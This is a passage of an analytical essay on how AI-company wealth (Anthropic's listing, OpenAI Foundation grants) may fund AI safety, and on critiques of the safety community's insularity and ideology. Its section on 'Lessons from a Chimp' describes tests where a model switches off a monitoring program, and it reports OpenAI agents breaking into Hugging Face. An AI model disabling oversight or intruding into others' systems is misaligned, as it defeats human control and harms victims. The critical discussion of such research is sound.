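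Nearly all the money from the sale went to the company. The charitable money would come from shares that the founders, the staff and Anthropic itself still hold. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings that add up to 1.70 billion shares, so at the listing price the pledge is worth

0.8 × 1.70 billion × $83 ≈ $113 billion.

An Associated Press article carried by KSL gives $112 billion. Each dollar on the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.4 billion. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the same pledge was worth only about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

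In October, Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, though the plan still needed stockholders' approval. The shares are worth $75 billion at the listing price. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* had valued them at $48 billion, using the company's valuation in May. The board may add another 2% of shares each time the valuation rises 50% above a baseline, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, but Anthropic has not published the baseline. According to Olson (2026), *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and can give money to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, but not to political campaigns or lobbyists. Anthropic therefore keeps control of the money until the fund spends it.

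About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of shares. Some early employees got a three-to-one match, so a gift of $1 million in shares sent $4 million to charity. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). If that 20% includes both the 5% fund and the founders' pledge, which covers 7.5% to 10% of the company depending on how one counts the shares, then staff gifts and the match make up most of the remaining 5% to 7.5%. This would be worth very roughly $60 billion to $110 billion at the listing price.

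Little of this can reach charities in 2026 because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The lock-up, an agreement that restricts sales by existing owners straight after a listing, allowed staff other than the founders to sell up to about 316 million shares from the first day. Those shares were worth $26 billion at the listing price, but the sellers do not have to donate the proceeds.

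### What the OpenAI Foundation plans

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it, a stake OpenAI valued at $130 billion in October 2025. That month, the foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience" but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion for the following year, a steep increase from the $7.6 million it granted in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the 2024 total included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, so about a quarter of it went to AI safety.

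The OpenAI Foundation now has three priority programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and help for civil society. The life sciences programme has published the most detail. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health*. They argued that AI can make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new data, but that biology needs more observations, which no single institution has enough reason to pay for. One project will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes drug molecules. For the civil society programme, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, including arts organisations and local news outlets.

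AI resilience is harder to classify. The programme, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers model safety, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, whether natural or made with AI. Sam Altman wants people to think about safety in a "resilience-style" way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave well, while resilience work prepares society to cope if some system doesn't. Both could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but better vaccines would not help much against a superintelligence that had already escaped human control. So part of the $250 million that Manifund expects from the foundation in 2026 may go to work that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, so alignment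 has at least one expert advocate there.

The table separates promises from money that has already gone out.

| Commitment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $113 billion at $83 a share | Public promise about shares they still hold |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at $83 a share | Company plan, which needed stockholder approval |
| Anthropic staff gifts and match | No published total | Donors cannot take back completed gifts, but the rest are pledges |
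| Anthropic's work on AI and jobs | $200 million | Company commitment |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion | Promise without a time frame |
| OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | At least $1 billion in a year | Promise, partly turned into grants |
| OpenAI Foundation's health data and 2026 community grants | Over $175 million | Grants announced |
| OpenAI Foundation's 2025 community grants | $40.5 million | Grants made to 208 nonprofits |
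| OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2024 | $7.6 million | Paid, according to its tax filing |

Only the two smallest amounts in the table, which total less than $50 million, have clearly been awarded to recipients in past years. Some gifts from Anthropic's staff are also complete. But an employee can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity, and decide years later which charity will get the money.

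### Forecasts of $30 billion to $40 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects roughly $40 billion a year, or as much as four or five Gates Foundations, if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). An adviser at JPMorgan estimated the increase at about $30 billion a year, according to Forbes BiH's *Bum umjetne inteligencije stvorio je novu generaciju mladih filantropa*.

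The three figures are close, but their agreement is weak evidence because they share the main assumptions that valuations will hold up and that donors will keep their promises fairly quickly. The Associated Press called Ransohoff's estimate "napkin math" about intended giving.

The founders' pledge, Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake add up to about $318 billion, so giving away $40 billion a year would use an eighth of the total annually. American law requires most private foundations to spend only about 5% of their assets a year, which would come to $16 billion here. If OpenAI also reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion and the foundation kept its 26%, the total would rise to $578 billion, and $40 billion would be a more manageable 7%. Berger's forecast therefore depends on the second listing, which OpenAI has said may come in 2027.

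Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier industrialists because they feel both the danger and the promise of the technology. But he says few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe". Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away nearly everything they have as quickly as they can, but have found this difficult because their fortune keeps growing.

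None of the three forecasts includes an estimate of how much would go to AI safety, so the table covers several possible shares. Longterm Wiki roughly estimated that 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving from 2017 to 2024 went to AI safety.

| Share for AI safety | If donors give $16 billion a year | If donors give $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 5% | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |
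| 12% | $1.9 billion | $4.8 billion |

Manifund expects about $1.85 billion of AI safety donations in 2026. Even 5% of Berger's figure would slightly more than double that total, while 2% of the lower figure would add only about a sixth.

Several facts suggest the share will be small. Anthropic says its own safety research will stay inside the company and the new fund will allow other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for people who lose work to AI. The OpenAI Foundation is spending heavily on health. Anthropic's employees also have many interests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked his audience to give $250,000 to fight factory farming, and he, his listeners and other donors who matched their gifts raised almost $2.5 million. Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme, estimated that 80% to 90% of the donors had never supported such work before and that most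 worked at AI companies.

Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they were worried about AI. Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. People who work on a risk every day may give more to reduce it, or they may feel they already contribute through their jobs.

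The field would also need people to spend the money well. Coefficient Giving's staff argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that their team could not grow fast enough. They were making their own grants and advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. They had closed one open call for proposals because they lacked the staff to run it while also looking for founders. If the main limit is a shortage of grantmakers, extra billions would sit in donors' accounts for some time or go to recipients that can absorb large sums.

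### Safety budgets and share prices

By its close on 24 November, Anthropic's stock had fallen 27% from its opening price. This cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $40 billion, which is as much as Berger expects all AI donors to give in a year and more than 20 times what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. No charity faced a shortfall that week, because nobody had yet set a budget based on the opening price. But the fall shows how badly a plan based on such pledges could go wrong.

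The price could fall much further. At $87.28 a share, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off quickly enough. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. But its revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, so the valuation is not absurd.

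Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because its funding increasingly comes from AI wealth. Her example is Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. If a crash cut such grants, outside investigators might have to lay off staff they would need for the next incident.

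This goes too far for Redwood's existing grant, because the money behind Coefficient Giving came mainly from Facebook, not Anthropic. In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more already in Good Ventures, and estimated the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million. Even if the stake has since grown fivefold, it would equal only about an eighth of the rest. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, is also spending heavily on AI, and its shares fell by nearly 3% on the day after Anthropic's debut, when Anthropic's fell by about 10%. A general collapse in AI stocks would reduce the Facebook money as well as the Anthropic money, and a fall in Meta's shares already reduced the Facebook money in 2022.

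This dependence is dangerous if share prices crash for a reason that leaves the risks from AI in place, such as higher interest rates or companies failing to earn back the cost of their data centres. Developers might then cut their own safety teams while continuing to train powerful models, just as outside groups ran short of money. A fall in share prices would do less harm if it happened because AI had stopped improving, since safety research would then be less urgent. If prices rise because AI is improving faster than expected, safety groups get more money when they need it most.

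Effective altruists have discussed this risk, for example in the forum post *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble*. One commenter there thought that technology stocks could be worth their high prices even if the chance of full AGI soon were below 10%, because models that make people more productive would be valuable anyway. That is a fair point about the average outcome, but a charity also has to be able to pay salaries if the stocks fall. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Many drew that lesson from the FTX collapse, but it is only partly useful here, because donors who all hold AI shares can lose their money at the same time.

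These donations differ from FTX's in at least one important way. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, pointed out that even if the whole industry collapsed and future gifts stopped, nobody would claw back past donations of honestly earned shares.

Kaufman also concluded that if much more money is coming next year, a donation does more good now, while money is scarce. Under Karnofsky's rough rule about diminishing returns, doubling the field's budget lowers the value of the next dollar by 38%. A donor who expects the field's income to double should therefore give early, unless there are no good projects to fund yet. A donor who expects a crash should instead keep some money in assets other than AI shares, to rescue good organisations afterwards. Since nobody knows which will happen, it makes sense for different donors to do different things.

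### The charge that Coefficient Giving favours Anthropic

PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reported the accusation.

The funder has financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A pause in AI development would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, so the funder would have a financial reason to turn PauseAI down, even if nobody at the funder thought about it that way.

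Tuna says that she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They have no stake in OpenAI. The transfer is a good answer to the suspicion that they hope to get richer from Anthropic. It does less to resolve a second conflict of interest, which is that philanthropists who want to do as much good as possible still have more to give away if Anthropic succeeds. Outsiders also can't check how the stake is managed, because the couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds it. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but charities would receive less if Anthropic's value kept rising.

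The better defence is that the funder disliked this kind of campaigning before Anthropic existed, as Karnofsky's 2016 worries about publicity show. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, later made a related argument in *lukeprog's quick takes*, named after his forum username. He credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years on matters such as export controls for chips and the companies' own safety policies. He thought public argument might be necessary but was only a small part of the work.

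A funder with these beliefs would probably reject PauseAI regardless of who owned shares in Anthropic. A commenter in the forum discussion about the AI bubble argued that funding a charity that became a commercial AI developer and funding lobbyists who want to stop AI might both have been mistakes, but that it was implausible that both were good causes. The funder had already chosen to work with developers when it supported OpenAI in 2017, though it could reasonably have changed its mind since.

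However, the funder's beliefs predate the shares but not the friendships. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already advising Open Philanthropy in 2016. Elmore may therefore be wrong about the motive but right that the funder sees the problem much as Anthropic does. The best test would compare how Coefficient Giving treats equally strong applications from groups that want to work with AI companies and groups that want to stop them. Only the funder has the records to do this, and its staff would still have to judge which applications were equally strong.

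The dispute would matter less if other donors supported campaigners. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports MIRI, and the Future of Life Institute has large funds of its own. But according to Transformer, it is reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI will receive little of the money from Anthropic's shares. In that case the new donations could shift the field towards cooperation with developers, simply because the campaigners would grow more slowly.

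### Reviewers with donors at the company

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, in February 2026. The policy recommends that independent bodies review developers' safety claims and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged on LessWrong that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

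Suppose a reviewer gets $8 million of its $20 million budget from Anthropic's staff (these numbers are invented). It appears to meet the requirement because it owns no shares, but it could lose much of its income after publishing a damaging report, without anyone at Anthropic giving an order. If the share price fell, its donors would become poorer, and some might also take offence. An EA Forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would hesitate to "bite the hand that feeds them".

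Many of the staff who give to such groups may be those who most want an honest review, but reviewers cannot rely on this when their findings threaten the donors' own work. Karnofsky also argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. He may be right that companies will adopt these more readily, but critics see motivated reasoning because these measures also cost Anthropic's shareholders least.

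Another reply is that financial auditors take money directly from the companies they audit, which is a closer tie than donations from individual employees. But auditors work under detailed professional rules, and investors can sue them for negligence. Nonprofits that review AI models face far fewer such rules, so they have more need to protect their independence in other ways. They could limit how much they accept from any one company's staff and publish the totals. Donors could also give through pooled funds such as those run by Longview or Astralis, whose staff choose the recipients. Selling shares before donating would also help, because it would end the donor's financial interest in those shares and protect the charity from a later fall in their price.

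The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest that it cannot resolve by giving through an intermediary. It appoints OpenAI's board, and nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. If the foundation's directors made OpenAI delay a dangerous model and the company lost a tenth of its $500 billion value, the foundation would lose $13 billion, which is 13 times what it promised in March to give away over the following year.

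## Studies and critiques of the community as a whole

Owning shares in AI companies may bias people who work in AI safety. So may reading the same forums, following the same career advice and often depending on the same funders. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying these habits in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into what had been a small, close-knit group.

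*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The term is neutral; the political scientist Peter Haas applied it to the scientists whose correct findings helped persuade governments to protect the ozone layer.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The study is qualitative, so it interprets the community's writing and practices without trying to measure their effects. It covers four activities, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed when it announced a talk by Ahmed:

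- Web forums and career advice give newcomers reasons to join and people to ask for help.
- Forecasts of when AGI will arrive make the work seem urgent.
- Research papers turn a general worry into problems that a student can work on and a donor can fund.
- Prize competitions pay people to think about the community's questions, including people who don't belong to it.

These activities support one another. A forecast may lead a student to apply for a fellowship, the fellowship may lead to a paper, and other students can then discuss the paper on a forum. Ahmed and her colleagues also argue that members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations keep the community's ideas in public debate.

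In a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled that some computer science professors had used money from the FTX Future Fund to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching, and that they thought of it as an ordinary grant. She also met people in effective altruism T-shirts who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. So people can join for the money or the community without holding the beliefs, and they may or may not adopt them later.

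A study of this kind can show how a community recruits and how its ideas spread, but not how much of the growth these habits caused, because nobody can observe the field with the same technology and donors but no forums. Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors what their work would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023. The community did survive the collapse of FTX, which fits the idea that shared habits hold it together, but its other donors and ChatGPT also helped.

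The study is more useful as a warning that people who agree may not have formed their opinions independently. If five advisers each have a 70% chance of judging a project correctly and judge it independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five take their opinion from the same forum post, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and a donor who consults all five learns no more than from consulting one. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism or not mention them. Where people follow that advice, outsiders can't tell how many independent opinions they are hearing.

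### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one kind of insularity by looking at how often AI safety researchers work with people in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

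The study then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Its main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group. This was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Shuffling the group labels among the authors many times showed that chance would rarely produce so much separation. Within five co-author links, 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

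Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the two fields is fragile, but most of this fragility comes from a few people writing an enormous number of papers. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, and that share drops to zero if the 100 best-connected authors are removed. The pattern is similar with shuffled labels, where the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the routes and the share still drops to zero.

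The separation is real, but the study doesn't show that it is unusual. People who work on speech recognition probably don't write many papers with people who work on robots either. 51% of the authors with at least two papers fell into a mixed category, although a single paper with both kinds of terms may be enough to put someone in it. Co-authorship data also miss researchers who read and cite each other without collaborating, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge.

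### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the field's growth has an ideological cause. Torres worked on AI safety as part of the movement for about ten years before becoming one of its fiercest critics. In a 2024 paper they gave the name TESCREAL to a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies:

- Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to overcome human biology.
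- Extropianism is an optimistic, mostly libertarian version of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that superintelligence will bring a sudden break in history.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to merging with machines and spreading through space.
- Rationalism here means the movement around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism and longtermism complete the list.

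Torres told Hendrix that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic when AGI looked like a fantasy. According to Torres, the founders had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would lead to either utopia or extinction. On this account, the people building AGI and the people warning about it belong to one movement, and Torres pointed out that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding. Gebru and Torres also trace the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. This claim has some basis, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of the British Eugenics Society.

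If they are right, uncertainty about AI was never much of an obstacle. Someone who believes that superintelligence will decide humanity's fate doesn't need to know how engineers will build it before giving money or changing careers. This fits the early years quite well. The Singularity Institute's founder moved from trying to speed up AI to warning about it, but never doubted its importance.

Torres goes further and says that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now. That is hard to believe, because the proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name already aimed at machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. Fear of such machines is old too. Wang quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines brought the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer. The narrower claim, that these ideologies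 influenced who founded the leading companies and when, is much more plausible.

Defenders call the critique guilt by association. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), Eli Sennesh and James Hughes objected that it treats groups with conflicting politics as one movement and ignores left-wing transhumanists. Torres replies that left-wing transhumanists have had little to do with the race to build AGI. Torres also concedes that many people at the AI companies reject these ideas or don't know about them, and mentions contacts at DeepMind who are critical of them. So the critique describes founders and early donors better than it describes typical engineers or professors who took funding to get a semester off teaching.

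Longtermism's roots in eugenics prove less than Gebru and Torres suggest. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, yet nobody rejects correlation coefficients because of that. Longtermism is more vulnerable to this criticism than statistics because it includes claims about which future lives would be best. But critics still have to show which of its current claims depend on eugenic prejudice.

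Torres's argument about definitions is better. If existential risk means losing humanity's potential, somebody has to say what that potential is, and some leading authors have included enhanced humans and space settlement. A future in which people stayed on Earth, roughly as they are now, might then count as a catastrophe. That should worry anyone who wants governments to adopt the term. The argument doesn't weaken the case for preventing extinction, since extinction would rule out every future people hope for, including the one Torres wants.

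### Race in safety research

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), applies the critique to anti-Blackness. Its theory comes from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, prosperous man as if he stood for all humanity. On this reading, in AI safety a harm counts as a catastrophe if it would reach that man, while harm to Black people counts only as "bias".

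The paper tests this by using a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. The model identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none of them mentions Black communities.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The model's instructions put most research on social bias under ethics, so a paper about a chatbot's racism usually couldn't count as safety. Silva acknowledges this and adds a measure that doesn't depend on the categories. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the other 251 study harm caused by safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that can work badly for speakers of African American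 English. Researchers who want AI systems to behave well have good reason to treat this as a safety failure.

The data support the charge of neglect but don't show that ideology caused it, because Silva looked for mentions of race only in safety and ethics papers. If papers on computer vision or faster training mention race just as rarely, the better explanation is that technical researchers in general seldom study the people affected by their work.

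One remedy is to define AI safety more broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They note that safety researchers often talk as if only some of these harms counted. Adopting the broader definition would make it easier for the toxicity research to reach safety researchers, but it wouldn't settle how donors should divide their money.

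### Criticism from inside

Some of the community's sharpest critics have been members. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk, published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argued that the field relied on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare. Few people held all these views, they said, yet a small group that did was defining which risks mattered to everyone. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from any theory of the ideal future, and to give more people a say in how much risk to accept.

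This is close to Torres's point about definitions, but it adds a practical proposal and leaves out the genealogy. The two authors also wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of offending funders.

*Doing EA Better*, a long post by about ten anonymous authors, followed in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. They complained that effective altruists welcome criticism of details but resist criticism of their basic assumptions or of who holds power. They also thought the movement relied too much on its own blogs for subjects that had academic experts, and left too many decisions to a few funders. They stayed anonymous because they thought people could lose jobs and grants for criticizing openly. Nobody can check how common such retaliation is, but fear of it is enough to keep some criticism private.

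More democracy could keep unusual ideas from being funded, however. A public vote in 2005 would almost certainly have given AI safety nothing, and the argument for hits-based giving is that a few people sometimes see what most have missed. That argument is a good defence of private donors who make unusual bets, but a weak one for a small group that wants to set policy for everybody else.

Other insiders worry about how newcomers form their beliefs. According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, some people leave introductory events confused by the arguments but convinced of the conclusions. The post also discusses the opposite view, that people may do useful work without understanding for themselves why it matters. That is true of an engineer with a good supervisor, but less so of someone who will one day decide which research to fund. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024),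 an interviewer asked 17 specialists what mistakes the community had made, and their answers included insularity and too little independent thinking.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI "scheming", one of the field's most prominent topics. An AI system schemes when it secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language.

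The psychologist Herbert Terrace trained a chimpanzee called Nim to use signs and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he saw that Nim was often repeating what his teachers had just signed. Researchers in the wider field had relied on striking anecdotes, attributed human abilities to animals they were fond of, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language.

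Summerfield and his colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming. If an experimenter tells a model to achieve its goal at any cost and the model then switches off a monitoring program, it may be scheming or just following the instruction. The experimenter has to repeat the test without the instruction to find out, and many studies lacked such controls. They also noted that much of the research came from a small group of people who already believed that AI threatens humanity, which makes wishful interpretation more likely.

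"Lessons from a Chimp" does not claim that scheming is impossible, and its comparison between research on AI scheming and research on ape language only goes so far. Whether the chimpanzee Nim had language depended on what was going on in his mind, but an AI system can do damage whatever is going on inside it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victims had the same problem whether or not "scheming" was the right word. The word matters more for prevention, because a system that misunderstood its instructions needs a different remedy from one that hid its intentions.

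It is also to the community's credit that this criticism came from an organization that employs many of its members, which shows that an insular field can still include people willing to say its experiments are poor.

### Speed, open discussion and rules for evidence

Defenders of the field's separate institutions say that universities are too slow. Transformer notes that a university laboratory could have afforded the few processors OpenAI used to build its first GPT model in 2018. FHI's 308 emails about one small grant may explain why people who thought time was short preferred to work outside universities.

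Forums can also correct mistakes quickly. Commenters found errors in McAleese's head count, and readers could dispute each input to Cotra's report while it was still a draft. A journal might have taken a year to publish the same objections. But forum commenters have mostly chosen to be there, and they are good at finding wrong numbers but less likely to ask whether the question itself makes sense.

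*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes formal rules. Navaie argues that most AI papers show that a system can do something, while a safety paper has to show that a system won't do something, even under pressure. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for a product, but the remaining 0.1% might include a catastrophe. Navaie therefore wants standards of evidence to rise with the possible damage, as they do in aviation. The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification, and four levels of disclosure for results that would be dangerous to publish in full.

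In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers against five criteria.

| Criterion | Papers that met it |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 |

Ten papers read by one person are very little evidence, and Navaie is preparing a larger study with a second reader. The last criterion is also hard for a new paper to meet, because other teams usually try to replicate a result after it is published. Still, even with a generous allowance for chance, the true share of papers with independent checks is probably below 28%.

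Speed and careful checking conflict less than they seem to, though strict rules for everything would take away the speed that the field's defenders value. A researcher can post a half-formed idea today and lose little if it is wrong, but a company that cites a safety result as a reason to release a model should wait until somebody else has checked it. Funders could pay for the checking, which few researchers will do for free because replications seldom help a career.

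### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

The most common public complaint about the community is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes three ways talk of extinction might distract from present harms: it might raise investment in AI, give technology executives more influence, or help companies steer discussion towards the future. For each, a critic has to show that it is happening, that talk of extinction is the cause, and that present harms get less attention as a result. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a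 real distraction, but companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

The only direct experiments are three online surveys with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

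The items about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely. In the second survey, though, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest survey.

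*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went too far in concluding from this that the distraction claim is false. The participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open whether it occurs in funding and regulation.

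Early signs suggested that concern about extinction was not drawing funding away from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, just after the big public statements about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These donors are mostly different people from those who fund AI safety, and Tallinn's grants seem unlikely to take money from Ford's.

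The evidence from policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal with present harms better.

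Conference papers are the best place to look for a longer trend. The table uses Silva's counts.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Ethics research nearly quadrupled while safety research grew 38-fold, so safety research did not grow by shrinking ethics research. But the share of ethics papers at the main machine learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Some researchers may have moved from bias to alignment for the jobs and grants. Tracking the people who published on ethics in 2020 would show how many did, but Silva only counted papers.

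Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training account for 72% of the new safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or keeping control of a system that may be working against its users, though safety groups publish a lot of that work outside conferences. At conferences, money given out of fear of extinction seems to have gone largely to research on how today's models behave rather than on distant risks.

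Displacement is most likely where both sides compete for the same limited resource, such as the time of a senator's staff. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist groups spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much room that left for anyone else. Nobody has measured this displacement. Measuring it will be harder now because American politicians who oppose diversity programmes have attacked research on discrimination for their own reasons, so they could be the cause of a decline in Washington's attention to biased AI.
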